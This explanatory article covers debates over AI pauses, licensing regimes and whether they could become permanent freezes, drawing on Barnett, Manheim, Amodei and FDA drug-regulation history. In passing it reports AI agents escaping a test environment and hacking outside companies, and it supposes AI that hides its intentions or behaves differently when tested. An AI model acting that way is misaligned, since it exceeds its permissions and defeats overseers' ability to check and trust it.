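# Fears that an AI pause or licensing regime would become a permanent freeze

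## What are an AI pause, a licensing regime and a permanent freeze?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to developing artificial intelligence above a stated level of capability or computing power, with the intention of resuming later. A licensing regime requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing certain AI systems. People who think advanced AI could slip out of human control have been proposing both since 2023. Some critics fear that either policy would lead to a permanent freeze, which is a halt that nobody ever lifts, whether it comes from an open ban or from rules nobody can satisfy. They expect that governments would keep extending the pause or would demand proofs of safety that no company could supply.

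How reasonable the fear is depends largely on what people mean by these terms, and they have often meant different things. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, his summary on Astral Codex Ten, that the participants could not agree on the basics of what "pause" meant. One of them, David Manheim, said afterwards that the misleading terms had surprised him most. He thought many opponents were attacking something the supporters had never wanted.

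### The basic terms

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. As newer models replace older ones at the frontier, a rule that names one model or a fixed amount of computing power will cover different models over time.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), his contribution to the same debate, put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at around $1 million. Rule-makers favor compute as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, while nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Most debaters therefore had in mind a pause in which governments would ban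 models that took more compute to train than GPT-4 had, and would monitor the trade in high-performance chips to detect violations.

A pause can also be much smaller than that, with one company stopping one activity without any law requiring it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

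Licensing is usually compared to the US Food and Drug Administration's system, under which the agency must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Alexander wrote that Manheim proposed an agency that would approve small systems and trivial new uses of old ones without close review, but would examine each new frontier model for danger, such as the ability to hack computers or spread copies of itself. The plan combined a pause with licensing, since development would pause only until the agency existed.

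Pacing, the newest of these terms, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without halting development. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies be allowed to use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could keep developing new models during the wait.

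Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use "pacing" more broadly than Amodei does. They define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed, and the first option on their list is a mandatory temporary pause until rules for resuming are ready. Amodei's narrower sense is more useful here, because a slowdown and a stop raise different worries about how they end.

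### What people have asked for since 2023

The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue, and the signatories said explicitly that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

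Six months was the minimum, though, and the letter has no maximum and no procedure for deciding that the pause is over. A footnote lists technologies that society has already paused: human cloning, human germline modification (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. When Barnett sorted past moratoriums later that year, he put gain-of-function research among the halts that ended quickly, and cloning and germline editing among those that became indefinite bans. The footnote was presumably meant only to show that society can stop a technology, but at least two of its four examples give critics strong evidence that a pause can become indefinite.

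Almost nobody defended the six-month pause for its own sake. According to Alexander, the organisers of the 2023 debate looked for someone to argue for a simple six-month pause and found no one. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Amodei wrote in 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI systems go wrong.

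Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME the same month, he called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would cap the compute anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as training methods grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy the cluster with an airstrike.

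Yudkowsky set no end date for his halt. He wrote that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, or about 30 years or more. The halt would be indefinite but not permanent, because its end depends on solving a technical problem that somebody might solve.

The Future of Life Institute released its two-line *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement applied to more capable AI than the 2023 letter did. It called for a prohibition only on superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition had no set length and would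 stand until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Automated AI development means AI doing the research behind better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Zvi Mowshowitz, endorsing the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise wrote that the employees wanted mechanisms ready for later and were not calling for a change of speed now. The employees did not say how long a slowdown should last, because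 they had not asked for one.

That wording let people with very different hopes sign the same text. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the danger of AI with the wrong goals, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". But some people who want a way to slow AI also fear a permanent freeze. Another OpenAI signatory, posting as viemccoy, promised accelerationist followers, who think AI should be developed faster or at least not slowed by government, "I will fight to ensure we don't pause forever". viemccoy also warned of a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". Mowshowitz reprinted both signatories' comments.

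### Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause

Barnett thought "indefinite pause" too vague to argue about, so he gave it two conditions. Legal restrictions on advanced AI amount to an indefinite pause if they

1. prevent advanced AI from proliferating for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would have done so under laissez-faire, and
2. have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever.

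Barnett's definition covers only restrictions that succeed in delaying advanced AI, because the ten years start in the year when it would have spread with no rules at all. If that year is 2030, restrictions meet the first condition only if they hold off advanced AI until after 2040. A law in force from 2027 to 2038 would not meet it if advanced AI spread in 2039, because the law would have lasted eleven years but delayed advanced AI by only nine. A law that other countries ignored would also fail if advanced AI still spread from abroad in 2030.

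The second condition excludes long halts with a known end. A treaty that banned frontier training for exactly fifteen years might delay AI by more than a decade, but everyone could plan for its expiry.

The main weakness is the imaginary date, because nobody will ever observe the world without the rules. In 2041, two honest people could look at the same history and disagree about whether an indefinite pause had happened.

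### Four outcomes that people confuse

With that definition in hand it is possible to pull apart four things that critics and advocates alike tend to lump together.

- A short pause ends within months or a few years, either on a date or soon after developers pass some test. The 2023 letter would have produced one if the halt had ended near its six-month minimum.
- An indefinite pause has no fixed end date. It could end next spring or outlive everyone now alive. Barnett's version adds the ten years of delay.
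- A de facto ban leaves an activity legal but practically impossible. Barnett's example is nuclear energy in the United States, where building a plant is nominally legal and capacity has been flat since 1990, in part, he argues, because regulators could keep tightening the rules.
- A permanent freeze is a halt that nobody ever lifts.

The term "de facto ban" describes a halt's legal form, while the other names describe how long a halt lasts. A de facto ban can last for a few years or for centuries.

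The most important confusion is between "indefinite" and "permanent", and much of the dispute over AI pauses depends on it. An indefinite halt has no set end, whereas calling a halt permanent predicts that nobody with the power to end it ever will. No one can observe that a halt is permanent, only that it has not ended yet. Barnett wrote that it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift the bans on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. Alexander, a sympathetic reader, slightly misstated this when he wrote of temporary moratoria that "later became permanent". A critic who proves that an AI pause would probably last fifteen years has identified a serious problem, but has not shown that the pause would be permanent.

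These categories can overlap. Suppose a country requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and its agency must grant one to any developer who can show that the planned model will not deceive its overseers. Over eight years, the agency refuses all thirty applications it receives for lack of evidence. The country formally has a licensing regime and no pause, but the refusals amount to a de facto ban. It does not yet have an indefinite pause in Barnett's sense, because eight years of refusals cannot have caused more than ten years of delay, but it is heading towards one.

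Whether the country has a permanent freeze depends on what happens later. If a laboratory discovers in the ninth year how to read a model's intentions, and the agency accepts the method and approves application thirty-one, the ban will have lasted nine years. If no such method is possible and no later legislature relaxes the test, the same statute was a permanent freeze from its first day, though nobody could have known. Real proposals share this uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that companies must keep the existential risk they create below 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. The rule paces AI development if assessors can certify such a figure, but it is a de facto ban if none of them ever will.

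In the other case, a legislature forbids the same training runs for two years and writes the expiry date into the law. It then renews the ban for two more years just before each expiry, seven times in all, so the ban lasts sixteen years. Throughout that time, the law sets a fixed end date less than two years away, but by the fourth renewal or so the date on which the ban will actually end is no longer predictable. Barnett asked for a date that is both fixed and predictable, so once the delay passes ten years, this series of short pauses is an indefinite pause. It is still not a permanent freeze, because the legislature could let the ban lapse at each vote.

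### Where matters stand in December 2026

No general halt to AI development is in force, but the heads of leading AI companies now support limits. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his case for pacing, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made new appeals within hours of each other. Amodei suggested that government should have the authority to block training or releases, which would effectively be a licensing power. In the eleven weeks between the September essay and the November appeals, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

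In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His request therefore differs from that of the 2023 signatories. In the same essay, he disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first big stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reported the news on the forum LessWrong, called it a pause. Both terms fit the definition above, because one company halted one kind of work and said when it would resume.

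Others want much more, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has been pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. On the other side, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, arguing that large companies could absorb its fixed costs but start-ups could not. The fear that the rules would never end is a separate objection, and it comes from a more mixed group of people.

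## Who fears a permanent freeze, and how does the argument run?

Few of the people who fear a permanent freeze have set out the whole argument. Most press one part of it, usually that governments rarely give up a power once they have it, and take the rest for granted. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Governments adopt a pause or a licensing regime.
2. The restriction outlives its reasons, staying in force after the danger has passed or after developers have learned to manage it.
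3. The restriction holds wherever somebody could build advanced AI.
4. Nobody reverses it later.

The outcome these critics fear requires all four. Without the first, there is no restriction. If the second fails, governments lift the halt once it has achieved its purpose. (The critics are not complaining about a danger that never passes, which could justify a permanent halt.) If the third fails, somebody builds advanced AI abroad or in secret, regardless of the law at home. If the fourth fails, the freeze lasts a long time but eventually ends.

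Because all four must come true together, their probabilities multiply:

P(permanent freeze) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance should give the whole argument 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each, the total is 41%. If the third premise drops to 10% while the other three stay at 80%, the total falls to 5%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

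The word "given" is important because the premises are not independent. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the whole world would ever obey a ban on advanced AI. The sceptic should use a different number for the third premise, because its probability is calculated as if the first two had already come true. Perhaps the United States and China signed a treaty and kept it going for years longer than they needed to. In that world, the chance of general obedience might be 40%. Multiplying four offhand guesses without this adjustment will probably give an answer that is too low.

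The fourth premise, that the freeze never ends, is harder to satisfy than it looks because even a small chance of reversal adds up over time. If there is a 10% chance each decade that somebody ends the freeze, it has a 35% chance of lasting one century and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five. So anyone who predicts permanence needs a reason to think that reversal gets harder over time. One such reason would be a world government strong enough to crush dissent. Another is the claim that a field that loses its momentum never gets it back.

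### Barnett's three routes and his estimate

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (September 2023) makes the most careful case for the early premises. It describes three ways an indefinite pause could happen.

- Governments could write an explicit ban into law because they feared AI in general, as many people fear human cloning.
- They could adopt a temporary halt and then extend it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to phase out all its nuclear plants.
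- They could write rules so strict that they amounted to a ban, which is how Barnett sees American nuclear regulation.

He thought a temporary halt would probably be extended by default, since he knew of no way to prove a new AI system safe in a strict sense. Other groups, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, might also take over the pause for their own purposes.

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. He defined advanced AI as AI that could automate nearly all human intellectual labor for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent thought. So a law that left existing chatbots on sale but kept advanced AI from spreading would count as an indefinite pause if it met his two conditions on delay and expiry.

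His estimate covers the first premise completely and the next two in part. The restriction has to hold back advanced AI for more than a decade, so it must hold in most of the places that matter, but only for that long. It need not outlive the reasons for it, so a fifteen-year delay that everyone later agreed had been wise would still count. The estimate does not cover the fourth premise, because an indefinite pause need not be permanent.

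Citing Barnett's 50% as the chance that regulation would end AI for good therefore misuses it. He discussed that outcome separately, imagining that citizens of a stable world government might come to see technological stasis as natural, or that humanity might die out from another cause before lifting the halt. He did not find such scenarios "particularly plausible". If, for illustration, one in ten indefinite pauses became permanent, his range would imply a 1% to 5% chance of a permanent freeze.

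His policy views were also milder than his essay's title might suggest. He was "quite uncertain" about the costs and benefits of a brief pause. He was sympathetic to making AI companies carry liability insurance and to requiring licences to deploy powerful systems, though he wanted to see the details first. Under a deployment licence, a company could train a model freely but would need approval to release it.

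Depending on its details, a deployment licence could itself turn into his third route. One supporter of a moratorium, replying under the essay, wanted continued restrictions on any systems "that aren't pretty rigorously provably safe, forever". The supporter hoped that safe systems would eventually pass, but Barnett doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades, "or perhaps even centuries". If he is right, the supporter's rule would stop nearly all systems even if nobody intended a ban.

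Much of the essay is about the third premise. Barnett argued that governments could probably not sustain a halt for more than a few decades without a global police state. He acknowledged that this could show either that an indefinite pause is infeasible or how terrible one would be. Another commenter took the first view, arguing that a worldwide freeze is unlikely because people and states "will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism".

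### Accelerationists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objects to any slowing of AI, not only a permanent freeze. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If he is right, even a six-month pause would cost lives, so evidence that the pause would end on time would not answer his objection.

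Andreessen does supply material for the second premise. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reproduces his list of the bad ideas he blames for a sixty-year campaign against technology, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle", which holds that people introducing something new should first have to show it is safe. He writes that the principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. Whether that historical claim is true doesn't depend on the value of AI.

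Not all accelerationists oppose slowing down. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, published ten days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, Venkatesh Rao (2026) sided with Amodei on accelerationist grounds. Rao's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts an old military saying that careful work gets finished sooner than hurried work. Someone can support pacing and still fear a permanent freeze, because pacing involves no halt that someone would later have to lift. The OpenAI employee viemccoy, who signed the pacing letter while promising to fight an endless pause, seems to hold a similar view.

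### Thiel and the fear of a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, mainly fears the government that would enforce a freeze. He explained why in *Apocalypse Now*, an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview. Novelists of around 1900 had imagined an Antichrist who took over the world, Thiel said, but they could not explain why anyone would submit to him. Thiel thinks people would submit out of fear, because after 1945 they had weapons that could destroy everything, and a ruler who talked constantly about Armageddon could offer "peace and safety" in exchange for total power.

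AI is one of Thiel's examples. He argued that to stop everyone from programming a dangerous AI, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He expected such a state to have very high taxes and compared it to an East Germany with no escape. He did not deny that the technologies are dangerous, but he thought it "even more dangerous not to do them", because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed pie and drift towards tyranny.

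Thiel returned to the theme in July 2026 in an essay co-written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. According to Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), the essay casts AI safety researchers as unwittingly building what a future world ruler would need, including treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums. Lichtenberg pointed out that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's own companies. He also complained that the theory shuts down debate, since nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with a servant of the Antichrist. Thiel's interests don't make his argument wrong, but the second complaint is more serious, because a theory that treats all coordination as groundwork for tyranny cannot help anyone tell a two-year treaty from a permanent one.

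In the Hoover interview, Thiel speculated that the one-world state would come first and then fail, and that "somehow the AI still goes mad". In that scenario, the third or fourth premise turns out to be false, and humanity gets both the tyranny and the catastrophe. His warning is therefore also not quite a prediction of a permanent freeze.

In the summer of 2026 he added a warning that fits badly with the first. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he told the Aspen Ideas Festival that the pope's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and hand China the advantage. A rule that binds only Americans might do that, but it would not freeze AI, while a rule that might freeze AI by also binding China would give China no lead. Thiel could reply that a national rule would come first and a global one later, but the two warnings would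 still be about different policies, and evidence for one would not support the other.

### Libertarian institutes

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued against pauses and licences all year, mostly for reasons other than the risk that they would become permanent. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to AI companies asking for a pause, citing incidents in which models had escaped control during testing. Cato's Juan Londoño replied in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that companies should take loss of control seriously and fix their test environments. He thought a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders of computer systems and stop medical advances such as new viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. These harms would begin as soon as a pause did and mostly stop growing when it ended.

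His colleague Jennifer Huddleston likewise wrote in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) that there are ways to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". On licensing, Londoño argued in the Washington Examiner that the government could work through its existing voluntary guidelines and agreements. He compared AI with the early internet, where he thinks rules that put safety above everything would have been disastrous.

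Cato also gives a reason to doubt the first premise, at least in the United States. After the November elections, Londoño wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress have an appetite for heavy-handed AI rules, but that their bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The threat of a veto makes a strict law less likely for now, but it is weak protection over the decades that Barnett had in mind, because a later president might sign such a law.

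Other free-market writers come closer to the full argument. An essay at Law & Liberty supports the second premise by arguing that officials who license AI will refuse too often, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but hardly notices when a good one never appears. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* cites broadcasting as a precedent, saying that federal licensing of the airwaves left three big networks in charge for decades. But it also says the stagnation ended when cable television grew up outside the regulator's reach, so the example supports the second premise but counts against the third. Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* says licensing would delay AI's harms only "for a short while", and warns instead that a few giant companies would gain power.

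### Writers who accept some of the risk

Several people who think AI could be catastrophic also think that never building it would be a catastrophe. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) collected some of their statements to dispute them. Sam Altman said that humanity would either work out how to make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Scott Alexander thought it more likely than not that without AI the world would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Both statements are about how bad a freeze would be, not how likely it is, but they explain why someone might worry about even a 2% chance of one.

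Others in this group worry about how a halt would be kept in place or how it would come about. Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that public hostility could push governments into a ban that never ends.

Some opponents of a pause expect it to be temporary. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume "in a worse position later on". Eli Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, but he would restart development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. He would then go as slowly as he could without losing to China. Under his plan, the United States would lift its pause if the third premise failed.

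## How could a temporary rule or a licence requirement become a lasting ban?

A rule can outlast its reasons even if nobody wants a permanent ban. Officials may have more to fear from one bad approval than from years of delay, or the law may demand proof that developers cannot supply. Economists and political scientists have studied such problems mostly in other industries. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a similar process for AI, under which companies would release models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

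### Unequal blame for disasters and delays

How far fear of blame would distort an official's decision to license a new AI system depends on the numbers. Let p be the chance of a disaster, A the blame for approving a system that causes one, and D the blame for delaying a safe system. An official who cares only about blame will approve if

p × A < (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p < D / (A + D).

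Suppose an official would get 100 units of blame for approving a system that causes a disaster, and 1 unit for refusing a safe one. To minimise expected blame, the official would approve a system only if its chance of disaster were below 1/101, or about 1%. If a disaster is only 10 times as bad for society as delaying a safe system, the right cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%. The official would therefore refuse a system with a 5% chance of disaster, since the expected blame is 5 units for approving it and 0.95 for refusing. But society would be better off with the system, because the expected harm is 0.5 units if it is approved and 0.95 if it is refused.

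But if the possible harm is human extinction, society's own ratio may be far higher than 10 to 1, in which case a strict cutoff isn't a bias. At 10,000 to 1, the right cutoff is about 0.01%, so an official who approves anything with a risk below 1% is much too lenient. Fear of blame would also be a poor safeguard against extinction, because no one would survive to blame the official.

The right ratio depends partly on how much future people count. Nick Bostrom argued on utilitarian grounds that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably final disaster) by one percentage point. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett finds this argument weak, partly because it assumes that replacing everyone alive today with other people would be no moral loss and that a million years of delay would not change how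 good the eventual civilization was. Barnett also cites work by the economist Chad Jones suggesting that people might accept a surprisingly high existential risk to get AI sooner.

There is good evidence that regulators get more blame for approving harmful products than for holding back useful ones. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress that his agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Hearings to criticize approvals had been so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman put this down to how visible the victims are. A harmful drug leaves injured patients and grieving families who can testify, while the families of people who die waiting for a good drug usually can't trace the deaths to an official's decision.

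Seidman added that the same bias can produce too little protection. People will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer. The future victims of an AI catastrophe are as anonymous as the miners who might die next year, while the companies and customers who want a new model are easy to see. The bias may therefore favor approval until a major accident happens, after which it would favor refusal.

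The blame for delay can also rise. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). In the example above, a protest movement that raised D from 1 to 10 would move the official's cutoff from 1% to 9%, the level society wants. But AIDS patients knew that the delay affected them and what they were waiting for, whereas someone with a disease that an unbuilt AI would have cured doesn't know about the cure or the model.

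### What happened to drugs after 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she thought its maker had not tested it adequately. Congress still amended the law in 1962 to make companies prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and to give the FDA control over human trials.

The 1962 drug amendments also changed what happened if the FDA did nothing. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling its drug unless the FDA rejected the application within 60 days, or 180 at most. After 1962, the company had to wait until the FDA approved the drug, however long that took.

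The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he fitted a model to the years 1948–62, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of formulas already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

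The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that the number of really important ones had held steady for 22 years. It was right about the timing, since introductions had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 amendments. But Peltzman attributed that earlier fall to ordinary market conditions, and his model predicted a recovery that never came. He also noted that American introductions fell by about half relative to Britain's, which a worldwide shortage of new ideas would not explain.

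Other parts of Peltzman's case are weaker. The 1973 article leaves out drug safety, so the tax figure doesn't count any disasters the amendments prevented. He also found little sign that the law had kept out bad drugs more than good ones, but one of his own tests suggests it did. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective, unproven or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The later rate is about half the earlier one, though he judged the difference too uncertain to rely on. An economist on a later government review panel concluded that the available evidence could not firmly establish whether consumers had gained or lost overall.

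Even on Peltzman's figures, the amendments slowed the arrival of new drugs, but companies still introduced about 16 a year because they could run trials that satisfied the FDA. A licensing regime for AI could be much closer to a ban if developers had no comparable way to satisfy the regulator.

### A burden of proof that nobody can meet

Barnett doubted that developers could prove an AI safe, since it might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law requires such proof before a halt can end, the halt continues without anyone voting to extend it.

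Safety can be hard to prove by testing. Even if trials matched real use exactly, testers would need about 300 in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per trial was below 1%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. No number of trials could show that the chance was zero, which is what strict proof requires. And if the AI behaved well because it detected that it was in a trial, even a million trials without a disaster would be weak evidence.

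Drug regulators have never demanded proof in this strict sense. Commissioner George Larrick told Congress in 1964 that if the FDA had used the dictionary definition of safety, it would have had to take insulin off the market. A statistical consultant to the agency told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the FDA applied the highest standards. Officials approved drugs on imperfect evidence because they weighed the risks against the benefits. They had one advantage over a future AI regulator, because a drug cannot behave differently when someone is watching it.

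David Manheim's answer to Barnett is that lasting rules can still allow safe systems. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), he proposed sorting future models into three groups. Governments would ban models that posed unacceptable risks, require approval for high-risk ones, and let companies freely deploy low-risk ones. The moratorium on each dangerous type would be indefinite, but "it would not permanently ban all future AI technologies". Safety experts would help to run the system and would relax the rules for a type of model as they came to agree that it was safe enough. He did not want a fixed policy because he expected the technology to outpace it.

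Barnett and Manheim argued about this in the comments under Barnett's essay. Barnett said he was fine with lasting rules against dangerous AI, if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends. Manheim repeated that few supporters wanted that kind of moratorium. He thought it "foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button" just because people might not need the extra time, and he doubted that anyone could build one later.

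Manheim is right that a permanent rule need not be a permanent freeze, but he was inconsistent about how much proof he wanted. In his essay, he would allow systems that "reasonably demonstrate that they are low risk", though he admitted it was unclear how they would do so. But he was also the supporter who, in a comment under Barnett's essay, wanted to keep restricting any system that was not rigorously provably safe. A regulator could license many systems if it accepted reasonable evidence, but might license none for decades if it insisted on rigorous proof.

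The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, sees the FDA's flexibility as an advantage. Manufacturers carry the burden of proof, but the agency can adjust how much evidence it requires based on a product's intended use. The same discretion would let a nervous agency require more evidence each year. It is also harder to tailor the evidence for a general-purpose model, which has no single use for a trial to cover. In *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the basic objection that AI models are not drugs.

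A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to FDA registration, while AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The comparison overstates the regulator's share of the delay, since most of a drug's years go into research and trials. Still, a one-year review would use up most of such a model's commercial life, so an agency could make frontier models hardly worth building even if it approved every application.

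### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of American government. He argued that the government takes on new powers in a war or a depression and gives up only some of them when the crisis passes. Income tax withholding, for example, began as a way to raise money during the Second World War, and American employers still do it. Higgs was writing about government as a whole, but his argument suggests that an AI accident would bring in strict rules, that some of them would remain after the crisis, and that the next accident would add more. Barnett sees this ratchet in American nuclear licensing.

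The drug industry's paperwork seems to fit this pattern. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new drug in 1938, 73 for another in 1948, 430 for one in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. Its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. These were different drugs, but the demands had been growing even without a new law, since the largest proportional jump came by 1962, probably too early for that year's amendments to explain much of it.

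Lawmakers may respond to a disaster with permanent rules that would not have prevented it. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a 2024 Cato Institute article by Hooper and Henderson, cites drug researchers who think that the amendments Congress passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, would not have kept the drug off the American market.

However, the FDA has also relaxed its drug approvals several times. From 1968 to 1972 it approved no new heart drugs, and FDA staff told Seidman that one official who distrusted the companies had been able to block the drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and listed useful medicines that only the British could get. FDA managers came to agree that approvals were delayed, moved some of the cautious reviewers to other jobs and approved more drugs. Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. Congress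 was less pleased and held hearings about the reassignments.

Wardell got further with the FDA than Peltzman had because he could name drugs that Britain had and Americans were missing. Senator Gaylord Nelson had challenged Peltzman to "name one, just one significant drug entity" of that kind. Peltzman declined, saying that he was no pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed. A worldwide freeze on AI would be harder to argue against than a ban in one country, because critics could not point to what people abroad were getting from AI. They would be in Peltzman's position, arguing for benefits that nobody had seen.

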